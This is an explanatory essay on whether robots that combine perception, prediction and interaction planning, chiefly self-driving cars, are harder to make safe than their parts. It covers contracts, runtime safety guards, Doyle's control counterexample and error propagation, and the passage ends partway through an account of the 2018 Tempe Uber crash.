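# Is a robot that combines perception, prediction and interaction harder to make safe than its parts?

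## The question and the parts of a robot that moves among people

A robot that works among people has to sense what is around it, predict what those people will do next, and choose actions that they will react to. Engineers call these tasks perception, prediction and interaction planning. Each has its own research community, data sets and performance scores, and researchers have raised those scores for years. Higher scores on each task do not guarantee that a robot that does all three is safe. Some roboticists think one of the tasks is the main obstacle, some think the problems arise when engineers combine the tasks, and some think engineers should never have split the work into separate tasks.

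Most of the evidence comes from automated driving, because cars have combined all three tasks on public roads and companies have recorded the miles driven. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. There is far less public evidence on delivery robots and on robot arms that share a workspace with people.

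### One merge, part by part

Take a driverless car on a highway on-ramp with a few seconds of ramp left. There is a gap in the lane it has to join, and behind the gap comes a car with a human at the wheel. (The figures in this example are only illustrative.)

Perception receives camera images, distances from lidar (a sensor that times reflected laser pulses) and speeds from radar. It outputs an estimate of the scene, usually the lane markings and a list of objects, each with a type, position and velocity. For the merge, the most important entry might describe a car in the target lane, 25 metres behind and travelling at 28 metres per second, plus or minus one.

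Prediction receives that list, the last few seconds of each object's movement and often a map, and passes on forecasts for the next several seconds. Since a driver can do more than one thing, a forecast normally contains several paths with a probability for each. It might give a 60 per cent chance that the driver holds speed and closes the gap, 30 per cent that they ease off, and 10 per cent that they move over a lane. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three things the robot cannot know in advance: another person's intent, how that person will respond to the robot's own moves, and sometimes whether the person is a pedestrian or a cyclist. The robot can only find out by watching, so the probabilities change with every new observation.

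Interaction planning takes in the scene, the forecasts, the route and the rules of the road, and produces a trajectory, which is a series of positions and speeds for the car itself. But the forecasts also depend on what the car does. If it signals and edges towards the line, the driver behind may open the gap or speed up to close it. The planner therefore needs a forecast for each action the car might take, and a part that issues one forecast before planning starts cannot supply that. Some planners model each driver as choosing the best action given what the others do, which is called game-theoretic planning.

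Control converts the trajectory into steering angle, throttle and brake pressure, and corrects any drift from the planned path. By then the car has moved and the driver behind has reacted, so the sensors take in a changed scene and the sequence runs again a fraction of a second later.

### Designs, tests and operating conditions

A modular system is a robot built from separately developed parts that pass defined outputs to one another. *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey of the field, treats this as the conventional design. Each part can have a component specification, a statement of what it must deliver and for which inputs. The specification for perception might require it to measure the speed of every car within 100 metres, correct to one metre per second, in daylight and on dry roads.

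An end-to-end model is a single learned model that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into actions. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interviewer describes the British company Wayve's system as sensor inputs, motion output and a gigantic neural network in the middle. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, agrees that this is right at a very simple level.

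The two terms overlap. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo points out in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that "end-to-end" describes how a system is trained and does not specify its layout. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, and a later one uses those objects to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's own trajectory. Training can adjust the whole system together.

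Engineers test either kind of system in two ways. In an open-loop test, they run it on recorded data, and its outputs do not change what happens next. Suppose the recording shows a human driver merging while the car behind slows down. If the system under test merges a second earlier or abandons the merge halfway, the car behind still slows exactly as recorded. Such a test can miss a great deal. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) found that a small network given the car's own past movement, but no camera or lidar data, planned about as well as systems that used those sensors, by the usual measures on a standard set of recorded drives.

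In a closed-loop test, the system's actions determine what it sees next. The test can take place on a road, on a track or in a simulator whose traffic reacts. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, warned in an October 2025 talk that open-loop results can look amazing without carrying over to how the car drives (transcript in CEO Interviews, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future*, 2025). He called evaluation the hardest of the three problems he discussed.

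Any result also holds only for an operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather a robot is approved for. A good record on dry city streets doesn't show that a car can merge safely at highway speed in rain. Defining the domain is also difficult. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where participants listed the completeness and correctness of the operating domain and its boundaries among the challenges.

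### What "harder" can mean

"Harder to build safely" runs together several claims that need separate evidence.

One claim is that the whole robot fails more often than the records of its parts suggest. Suppose that in 10,000 merges perception alone fails twice, prediction five times and planning three times. We would then expect the robot to fail about ten times, which is already more often than any single part. If it failed thirty times, the extra twenty would be the combination effect, meaning the failures beyond the number expected from testing the parts separately. These extra failures can arise because developers tested prediction on clean, hand-corrected tracks, while in the car it receives jittery ones from perception. Engineers call such a difference between the data a part was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use a distribution shift. The car can also crash even when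 every part meets its specification. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, follow the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in holding that reliability is not enough for safety, and they study how the errors of parts interact. Combining parts can also prevent failures, since a planner that leaves wide margins can tolerate many perception errors.

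A different claim is that a robot may fail no more often than expected but still need far more testing to prove it. If there are fifty lighting conditions, fifty driving styles and fifty road layouts, teams that test the parts separately have 150 items to cover, while a team that tests the whole car has 125,000 combinations.

Philip Koopman (2018), an engineer with decades of work on self-driving safety, showed how much such numbers matter in a calculation he presented at a NASA workshop. In his example, a fleet meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests for a billion miles. If the surprises come in 100 kinds, each kind turns up about ten times, and with luck engineers fix them all. If they come in 100,000 equally likely kinds, testing reveals about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only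 1.01 million. The developer has to put its evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing and fixing adds almost nothing to that argument.

Another claim is that nobody can assign the failures to one part. If the merge ends in a collision, each part may have worked acceptably. Perception measured the speed of the car behind as 27 metres per second when it was 28, an error within tolerance. Prediction gave a 30 per cent chance that the driver would slow down. The driver did not, but one case cannot show that the forecast was wrong. The planner chose a gap that would have been large enough at 27 metres per second. An investigator who checks each part separately finds nothing to repair.

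One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a company that replaces a modular system with a single network might reduce crashes but make the causes of the remaining ones harder to trace.

### Where roboticists put the difficulty

Researchers have not settled this question. They have yet to agree even on the core challenges, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers machines that act in the physical world.

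Many people in the industry point to rare situations. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in January 2026 that the challenge lies beyond 99 per cent autonomy, in the "long tail" of unusual events, as Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls these events the core problem. He counts as an edge case anything that the training data under-represent, and that includes new combinations of ordinary things. A stop sign on a fixed pole with a pedestrian's hand resting on it means stop and then go. A stop sign on a loose pole in a construction worker's hand means stay. Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps not that arrangement of them. (Koopman's combinations are combinations in the world, which is a separate matter from combining the parts of a robot, though a new scene may well be what exposes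 a weak joint between them.)

*Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Its example is a motorcyclist who has fallen and lies in the road facing traffic. Training minimises the average error, so a scene this rare hardly influences it, and the system can fail on that scene every time while its average error stays low. Adding data reduces the error slowly. If the loss, the measure of error in training, falls as the amount of data to the power of −0.1, then cutting it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ takes about 10⁴⁰ times as much data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua work at Mobileye, which makes driving systems, and the paper also presents the company's tool for finding such cases, so they have a commercial interest.

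Some of these failures are failures of perception. Mobileye's tool, for example, produced the hypothesis that a detector ranked people too low when their legs or head were out of view. The companies disagree about how to fix such failures. Waymo holds that cameras need to be supplemented with lidar and radar. Tesla's Elluswamy, quoted in New India Abroad's *Online fury at Tesla VP Elluswamy's need AI not sensors claim*, says that cameras already capture enough information and that the problem is extracting it.

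Others think that perception has become the easier part. According to Hawasly and colleagues, who worked at the British company Five, once cars can locate themselves and detect objects reliably, developers send them into places where they must negotiate with other drivers, and forecasting and planning become the hard part. They treat the two together because other drivers respond to what the car does. For example, the UK Highway Code asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Whether a merge obeys that rule depends on the other driver's response, which can't be forecast without considering the car's plan. Hawasly and colleagues conclude that showing compliance takes a design that carefully integrates perception, prediction, planning and control.

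Haimin Hu and his doctoral supervisor at Princeton, Jaime Fernández Fisac, go further and argue for treating safety, learning and interaction as one problem. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), Hu starts by asking how safe is safe enough when people may behave in arbitrary ways, a question he considers almost unanswerable. A car that avoids a fallen cyclist 99.9 per cent of the time may manage this only by always stopping and waiting. *From Gambits to Assurances* (Hu, 2025) gives an example of two sound parts that work badly together. A safety filter is a monitor that overrides the planner when the planner's action could lead to a state from which nothing can avert harm. If the planner pursues its goal without accounting for close calls, it keeps setting off the filter, and the robot performs poorly even though both parts work as intended.

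Hu and colleagues' main technical objection is that many safety methods treat the robot's knowledge as fixed. If the robot currently expects a driver to stay in lane, the safety calculation assumes that the driver always will. A designer can instead guard against everything the driver might do, but this makes the robot timid. Neither approach accounts for what the robot will learn in the next second. Hu and colleagues therefore calculate safety over the physical positions and the robot's changing probabilities together. They tested this in 1,000 simulated encounters with someone crossing the road who might be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A planner that trusted its best guess failed in 11 per cent of trials and took 4.49 seconds on average. One that guarded against both possibilities throughout never failed but averaged 6.27 seconds. Their planner also never failed, and it averaged 4.73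 seconds.

That clean record depends on the prediction part having already assigned at least 20 per cent probability to a type of person who would take the action the real person takes next. When the simulated person's behaviour broke this assumption, the joint planner failed in 3.3 per cent of trials.

British regulators have met the same difficulty in less mathematical form. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a workshop on inspection robots for railways, nuclear sites and similar places. Participants named the integration of subsystems, and of the robot as a whole, as a key challenge, along with many others that included off-the-shelf components and human supervision.

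Elluswamy thinks dividing the system into parts is the mistake. In the talk that CEO Interviews transcribed, he says Tesla used to build explicit modules because they were much easier to debug. He now calls the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined", and says that it can lose critical information and that carrying uncertainty through the entire system is really hard. In the merge, that uncertainty would be the "give or take one" on the other car's speed, which matters a good deal to a planner choosing between two tight gaps. He adds that nobody can write down all the judgements driving requires. For example, a car may cross into an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, and he doubts that a programmer can specify how to weigh the puddle against the risk of the lane. Kendall similarly says he founded Wayve in opposition to the classical approach of breaking driving into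 components and engineering them largely by hand.

Waymo partly agrees. It found that a large collection of small modules becomes unmaintainable, and it has moved to fewer, larger models, but it rejects using a single network. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate and that a car has no refresh button. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says a single network makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. All of these executives are defending designs that their companies sell, and Understanding AI suspects that the differences are smaller than either side admits. Anguelov prefers a few large components and says there is no consensus yet on whether there should be only one.

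## When guarantees for the parts cover the whole

Guarantees for a robot's parts can cover the whole robot. Suppose engineers write a component specification for each of perception, prediction and planning in the on-ramp merge, and prove that a merge cannot end in a collision if all three specifications hold. Every collision must then involve at least one broken specification. If each specification breaks in 0.1 per cent of merges, collisions can happen in at most 0.3 per cent.

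This is true even if the failures are correlated. Heavy rain might break all three specifications in the same merges, in which case only 0.1 per cent of merges would be bad. The figure reaches 0.3 per cent only if no two specifications break together. Mathematicians call this limit the union bound. Where it applies, combining the parts adds no failures, because the whole cannot fail more often than the sum of the parts' failure rates.

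Engineers have to count errors per merge, though, because the 0.1 per cent is a share of merges. A perception part that issues ten estimates a second produces 100 in a ten-second merge. If 0.1 per cent of estimates are wrong, the bound for the merge is 10 per cent.

The parts' failures also have to be measured in the right situations. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the rule for robots with learned parts. If one specification holds with probability at least p₁ and another with probability at least p₂, both hold with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1. Both probabilities must refer to the same complete runs, in which the parts use one another's outputs and the surroundings respond to the robot. A prediction part's record on clean, hand-corrected tracks comes from different runs, so it can't be used in the sum. The same rule applies to statistical confidence,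 so two results that each hold with 99.9 per cent confidence hold together with at least 99.8 per cent confidence.

Most of the difficulty is therefore in writing specifications strong enough to imply safety. In the collision described earlier, every part met its specification, but the specifications together did not guarantee a safe merge.

### Where estimation and control separate

In one case in control theory, engineers can design two parts separately without making the whole system perform any worse. The system must be linear, meaning that its state changes by a weighted sum of the current state and the control action. Disturbances and sensor noise must follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. The penalty to minimise must be quadratic, so doubling an error quadruples the penalty.

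One engineer can then build the best estimator of the state, called a Kalman filter, without considering what the controller is for, while another builds the best controller as if it received the exact state. By the separation principle, feeding the estimate into that controller gives the best possible combined system.

It works because the control action doesn't change the error in the estimate. The estimator receives a copy of each command and adds the command's predicted effect to the estimate, so the estimate and the true state shift by the same amount. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, cite a related principle, "under appropriate assumptions", as one reason engineers split camera-based driving into an estimator and a controller.

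### Doyle's counterexample

The separation principle guarantees the best average performance when the model is exact. In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that it guarantees no safety margin when the model is slightly wrong. His counterexample has only two state variables, x₁ and x₂, whose rates of change are:

x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w

x₂′ = x₂ + u + w

Here u is the control action and w is a random disturbance of strength σ. Both x₁ and x₂ grow without limit if left alone, so the controller must keep pushing them back towards zero. The only sensor measures x₁, with noise of strength 1. The optimal controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how heavily errors count relative to control effort.

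When the full state is visible, the best controller is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The best estimator corrects its estimates of x₁ and x₂ by d times the difference between the measured and predicted values, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If q and σ are both 1, f and d are both about 4.24.

Suppose the actuator is a little stronger or weaker than the model assumes, so that a command u has the effect of m times u. The design assumes that m, the loop gain, is exactly 1. If a car's brakes are 6 per cent stronger than expected, the gain is 1.06.

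If the controller has access to the full state, this idealised system is stable whenever m × f is greater than 2. Any gain above 0.47 meets that condition, with no upper limit, so overly strong brakes would not make it unstable.

With the estimator in the loop, stability requires (among other things) that two quantities stay positive:

d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0

1 + (1 − m)df > 0

The second condition fails when m exceeds 1 + 1/df, which is 1.056. The first fails when m is below 0.875, but the complete stability test raises that lower limit to 0.92. The combined system is therefore stable only for gains from 0.92 to 1.056. Although each part is the best of its kind, an actuator 6 per cent too strong makes the system unstable.

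Choosing other weights does not help. The upper limit is always below 1.0625 because f and d are always greater than 4, and larger weights make it worse.

| Both weights, q and σ | Gains tolerated with the full state visible | Gains tolerated with the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.47 | 0.92 to 1.056 |
| 100 | above 0.16 | 0.94 to 1.007 |
| 10,000 | above 0.02 | 0.990 to 1.0001 |

As the weights rise, the controller becomes more tolerant on its own but the combination becomes less tolerant, so an engineer who tested only the controller would conclude that the design was improving.

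The cause is the copy of the command that the estimator receives. When the gain is not exactly 1, the estimator miscalculates the effect of every command. The error in its estimate then depends on the control action, which in turn depends on the estimate, and the error and the control action can amplify each other.

As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the estimator as though extra noise entered the system. In this example, assuming very strong noise where the control action enters recovers almost all of the full-state controller's margin. The estimator is then no longer the best one for the real noise, and its designer must also consider what the controller needs, which the separation principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

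The example is consistent with the union bound. The estimator meets its specification, which is to have the smallest average error under an exact model. For the combined system to be safe, the parts' specifications also had to cover actuators that differ from the model, and neither did.

### Actions that gather information

A robot among people also departs from the separation principle in a more basic way, because its actions affect how much it can find out.

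For example, a controller has to bring an error of 10 down to zero. At each step it applies a push, which either raises or lowers the error by the size of the push. The direction is always the same but is unknown at the start. An estimator gives the two directions even odds, so the estimated average effect of any push is zero. If the controller treats this average as the true effect, pushing appears useless, so it does nothing. Without a push, there is no new information about the direction, so the odds stay even and the error stays at 10 forever.

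Suppose the controller instead tries a push of 1. The error becomes 11 or 9, so the controller can tell the direction from the result and remove the error with its next push. The squared errors over the two steps add up to 101 on average, compared with 200 for doing nothing.

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum called this dual control around 1960, because each action both moves the system and gathers information about it. In the merge, the car doesn't know whether the driver behind will make room. If it edges towards the line, the driver's reaction helps it find out. If it waits until it can predict the driver's response confidently, it may never be able to. The planner of Hu and colleagues, which tracked the robot's changing probabilities together with its position, accounts for this kind of learning.

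Separation fails here because the action affects how good the estimate is. The best controller has to account for everything it might learn as well as everywhere it might go, and the calculation grows so quickly that engineers can do it exactly only for small problems.

### Contracts, step by step

Engineers can aim for a combined system that is safe enough rather than the best possible one. They can specify each component with a contract of the form "if the inputs satisfy A, the outputs satisfy G". Vin and colleagues work through a contract for an emergency braking system that must keep a minimum distance from the car in front in a stated percentage of cases.

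They first split the system into a perception part that estimates the distance, a control part that chooses a throttle or brake signal, and an actuator that carries it out. Each part gets a contract. Perception must report the distance to within a set error. If the reported distance is below a danger threshold for the current speed, control must command full braking. When the actuator receives that command, it must slow the car by a given amount.

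The next step is to prove that the contracts together keep the car far enough from the one in front. If the distance estimate is roughly right, the car brakes in time, slows down and avoids a collision. Vin and colleagues had to write part of this argument as a formal proof for Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took them significant time. For a second example with a drone, an AI coding tool wrote the proofs in a few minutes and Lean checked them.

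Each contract then needs evidence, which can be of different kinds. Vin and colleagues proved the contract for the emergency-braking part of the control software. For the actuator, they assumed that the car slows as required with at least 99 per cent probability, reasoning that a manufacturer could test this separately. The probability that the union bound guarantees for the whole car then can't exceed 99 per cent, however good the other parts are.

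Perception is the hardest part to cover. The car has three distance sensors and uses the middle of their readings. The radar's reading is guaranteed to be within the permitted error if the car in front is wide enough. The same is true of the laser if there is no rain or snow. The camera system, which uses machine learning, has no guarantee. But if two of the three readings are within the permitted error, the middle one must be too. So behind a wide car in clear weather, the distance is reliable even if the camera is wrong, and testing is needed only for narrow vehicles or bad weather. Vin and colleagues report that this gave a stronger guarantee than testing the complete system for the same computing time.

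The reduction in testing depends on the design, since three learned cameras without guarantees would have left everything to test. The study also used simulated sensors, which added artificial errors to the true distance, and Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and the road to future work. A contract also guarantees nothing for inputs outside its assumption A, because a part formally satisfies its contract whenever A is false, whatever it outputs.

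In 2017, Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia proposed a related method, compositional falsification, which uses the split between parts to look for failures. They simulate a braking system once with a detector that is always right and once with a detector that is always wrong. If a situation is safe in both simulations, the detector's errors do not matter there. If it is unsafe in both, no improvement to the detector will help. The method then takes the situations that are safe only with the perfect detector and searches them for images that fool the real one. This takes far less computation than running the full system on every possible image, but as Vin and colleagues point out, a search for counterexamples doesn't give the probability of failure.

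### Perception contracts

Learned vision models come without specifications, so someone has to write their contracts. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) derive the contract from the whole vehicle's safety requirement. Their main example is a simulated electric car that uses a camera and a neural network to stay in its lane.

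The method starts with an ideal car that receives its true position and heading, and uses a condition that this car always maintains, for example that its tracking error never grows. It divides the possible positions and headings into regions and collects examples of the network's estimates in each. A simple formula fitted to these examples describes the network's typical bias, such as placing the car slightly too far left. An optimisation program then finds the smallest additional error that would make the controller break the condition. Any smaller error is acceptable, so this limit becomes the region's specification.

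Hsieh and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as every report from the network falls within the limits, and they check this on the actual controller code as well as on paper. They can't prove that the reports will stay within the limits, so they measure how often they do. The rate was above 90 per cent in some conditions but much lower in others, partly because the requirement they had chosen was very strict. They warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the car is safe, because nobody knows how the sampled conditions compare with those on real roads.

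Later work calls the result a perception contract. Miao and colleagues define it as a map from each true state to a set of permitted perception outputs, with two requirements. Conformance requires the real outputs to fall in the permitted set for every state in a chosen safe region and every environment the contract covers. Correctness requires the controller's action to keep the system in the safe region, whichever permitted output it receives. If both hold, a car in the region is still there after the next step, so a car that starts there stays there indefinitely.

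The step-by-step argument also holds when the robot's actions affect what it sees next, because a perception contract covers every state in the safe region, including those the robot reaches only through its earlier mistakes.

Miao and colleagues also use the contract while the car is driving. The car doesn't have access to its true state, so they apply the contract in reverse to find which true states could have produced perception's output. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these. If the car in front could be anywhere from 12 to 18 metres away, the controller treats the distance as 12 metres. They prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds and if any action that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one.

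They tested the method in simulation on a car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With perfect perception the car was safe in all of them. With the real vision networks it was safe in nine, all in clear weather, and in the other 45 it either hit the car in front or left its lane. The correction rescued 33 of those 45 and added an average of 2.8 per cent to the driving time. (Miao and colleagues had picked the five bad-weather settings because they were extreme, so 45 in 54 is no guide to ordinary driving.)

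The 12 remaining failures all involved breaches of conformance. The team had learned the reversed map from about 5,000 examples, and on new data its output contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. This is a very weak guarantee, because with an 8.8 per cent chance of a breach at each observation, the union bound passes 100 per cent after 12 observations, a tiny part of one drive. The car still avoided failure in 33 scenarios, presumably because many breaches were small or happened when it had room to spare.

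After correction, all 15 bad-weather scenarios ended safely with one controller, but only six did with another. Both controllers used the same vision networks and the same correction. They steer differently, so they take the car into different states and leave different amounts of room for error. An engineer therefore can't decide how accurate perception must be without knowing which controller will use it.

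Other researchers have extended these methods to two harder systems, an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates (*Refining Perception Contracts*, 2023). Describing the aircraft takes 6 numbers and the drone 12, compared with 3 for the lane-keeping car. The researchers also found conditions that could break the guarantee, such as a sun low on the horizon.

Two papers change how the analysis represents perception errors. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) build a model of the complete system that provably errs on the side of caution, and they test it on automatic braking with a current object detector. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) model the geometry of changes in the view. They object that most verification methods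 instead allow each pixel to change by a small amount. Real changes tend to alter many pixels together in a simple pattern.

### Guarding a part that nobody can verify

Engineers can also leave a part unverified and put a guard around it. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a programming system that does this for drones. Each guarded module contains a fast, unverified controller, a slower one proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them.

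The decision module checks the drone's state at fixed intervals. At each check it works out every state the drone could reach during the next two intervals under any commands at all. If one of those states is unsafe, such as a position inside a building, it hands control to the safe controller. It looks two intervals ahead because a full interval will pass before the next check, and the safe controller still needs time to act. Once the drone is well clear of danger, the fast controller takes over again. (When the obstacles are people who react, this worst-case calculation becomes a game against them.)

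Desai and colleagues prove that the drone never leaves the safe region if the safe controller can keep it there from any point in the region and all the programs run on schedule. They also prove that the safety properties of several modules all hold at once if each module is safe and no two modules write to the same output. Neither proof depends on how the fast controller works, so it can be a neural network or a supplier's closed software.

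The proofs depend on assumptions about the rest of the system and its environment. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's estimate of its own state is accurate within known bounds. In their surveillance example, every obstacle is static and already on the map, and there is no wind. These assumptions leave out most of the perception problem and all of the prediction problem that a robot faces among people.

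With the fast controller alone, the drone finished a short test course in 10 seconds but sometimes crashed. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 seconds with switching. In 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometres, safe controllers took over 109 times, each time averting a possible failure. The drone still crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer's operating system did not run the safe controller in time. These crashes do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the safe controller runs on time. Desai and colleagues believe that an operating system built for strict timing would prevent such crashes.

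*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) applies a similar idea to a wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot navigates with standard, unverified software. A separate safety program monitors the lidar data and must stop the robot if anything comes within five centimetres.

They verified the safety program's logic and the program that passes on speed commands. The safety program stores facts as "beliefs", and they proved that whenever it holds the belief that an obstacle is too close, it will eventually hold the belief that the robot has stopped. They also proved, in a simplified model of the speed-command program, that a stop request always replaces the navigation software's command with zero speed. In simulation, the safety program had to step in repeatedly, even after the team had adjusted the navigation software to avoid unsafe paths. In the laboratory, they moved obstacles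 into the robot's way, and it stopped every time.

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their proof does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators. The property they proved sets no deadline for stopping, because their tool could not express one, so a robot that stopped too late to avoid a collision would still satisfy it. The safety program and the navigation software shared a computer and a lidar, so one fault could disable both, although the design allows for separate hardware. Stopping in a hazardous place may itself be dangerous. They also have not proved how the safety of the whole robot follows from the interaction of its two halves.

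So the verified part is small and depends on large assumptions. The approach is still useful because a short program that stops a robot is much easier to check than a navigation system. It also catches errors that nobody predicted, though it can act only on data from the sensors.

### Specifying a pedestrian or a courteous merge

These methods all need a written specification, and critics doubt that one can be written for driving. Elluswamy gives the example of a car that crosses into an empty lane to avoid a puddle, a decision that takes judgement. A similar objection applies to perception, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

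Hsieh and colleagues accept that formal requirements for a vision network may make no sense, but argue that the safety of the whole system may not require them. Nobody can define a lane by the brightness of pixels, but it is easy to state that a car must stay between two lines, and from that requirement they calculated how accurate the network has to be. The network can even misread an occasional image, since the car moves only a little between images.

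The same reply works for some of what a car needs to know about pedestrians. For emergency braking, a specification might require perception to report anything taller than 30 centimetres in the car's path, with its distance correct to half a metre. (These figures, and the later ones for the merge, are illustrative.) This covers pedestrians without having to define what a pedestrian is, but it also makes the car brake for an empty cardboard box.

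Prediction is more demanding because people on foot and people on Segways move differently. A weaker specification can let perception report both possibilities when it can't distinguish them, and require the planner to guard against both. Simulated crossings by Hu and colleagues showed that this is safe but slow.

An engineer could define a courteous merge as one where the driver behind does not have to brake harder than, say, one metre per second squared. Anyone can check that on a recording afterwards. The planner's contract can guarantee it beforehand only by assuming something about the driver, for example that they will not speed up to close the gap. Nobody can vouch for the driver the way a manufacturer can vouch for a radar in clear weather. If drivers break the assumption in 1 per cent of merges, the contract cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 per cent, however good the robot's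 parts are.

The engineer can weaken the assumption until it covers everything a driver might do, but the car would then rarely merge in dense traffic. With a narrower assumption, someone has to find out how often drivers break it. Recordings of traffic between human drivers may not show this, because people may drive differently around a driverless car.

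## How perception errors reach prediction and planning

When no contract limits perception's errors, they pass into prediction and then planning, and they can grow along the way. A detector that places a car 5 centimetres too far forward is accurate by the usual standards, but a forecast based on that position can be off by 2 metres.

### From centimetres to metres

A detector normally computes more than it passes on. Its network might give an object a 55 per cent chance of being a pedestrian and a 40 per cent chance of being a cyclist, and its estimate of the object's distance might be much more certain than its estimate of the length. In many modular systems, prediction receives only one label, "pedestrian", and one box with a position, a size and a heading. Prediction then cannot distinguish a near-tie between two labels from a certainty. The box also leaves out most of what the camera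 recorded, such as the fact that a pedestrian is looking at a phone. Images carry richer information about unusual behaviour than boxes do, according to *Hard Cases Detection in Motion Prediction by Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024).

Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive moments and calculates how fast each object is moving. Suppose it compares two positions measured 0.1 seconds apart, and the second is 5 centimetres too far forward. The calculated speed is then too high by 0.05 ÷ 0.1, or 0.5 metres per second. If prediction assumes the object keeps this speed, the forecast for 4 seconds ahead is wrong by 0.5 × 4, or 2 metres, which is more than half the width of a motorway lane. A parked car whose box jitters like this can appear to be creeping into the road.

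Trackers reduce the problem by smoothing. If the position errors are typically 5 centimetres and independent of one another, a straight line fitted to eleven positions spanning one second gives a typical speed error of only 0.05 metres per second. The forecast is then about 20 centimetres out.

But tuning the tracker to smooth out jitter also makes it slow to register real changes. When the car ahead brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a line fitted to its positions over the past second gives its speed half a second ago, which is 2 metres per second too high. Over 4 seconds, that error adds 8 metres to the distance the car is forecast to travel.

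### Passing on the uncertainty

One remedy is for each part to report the uncertainty in its output. Perception can pass on a probability for every label and a margin of error for every measurement, and prediction can include them in its forecast. If the typical position error is σₓ, the typical speed error is σᵥ, and the two are independent, the typical forecast error after t seconds is √(σₓ² + σᵥ²t²). With errors of 0.2 metres and 0.5 metres per second, the forecast error is 0.54 metres after one second and 2.01 metres after four. A planner that receives these figures can leave more room around an object whose speed is uncertain.

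This only helps if the margins are right. A tracker that treats 100 measurements of a stationary object as independent will report a tenth of the uncertainty of a single measurement. If the same fault affects all 100, such as a slightly misaligned sensor, the error has not shrunk, and the planner receives a wrong estimate with too small a margin. The correction by Miao and colleagues described earlier, which passes on a set of possible states instead of probabilities, has the same weakness.

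### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, with a test operator at the wheel. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where the woman crossed. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes what the system did, based on the car's logs.

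| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
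| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly in its way |

Radar detected her in good time, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at 44 miles per hour, about 20 metres per second.

The trouble came from how the system predicted an object's path. It used the object's recent positions and the usual goal of anything with that label. It normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along it. It assigned no goal to an "other" object and treated it as standing still. Whenever the label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions. So after most changes it treated the woman as a new, motionless object, and when a label lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane as a vehicle or bicycle. Neither forecast had her crossing in front of the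 car.

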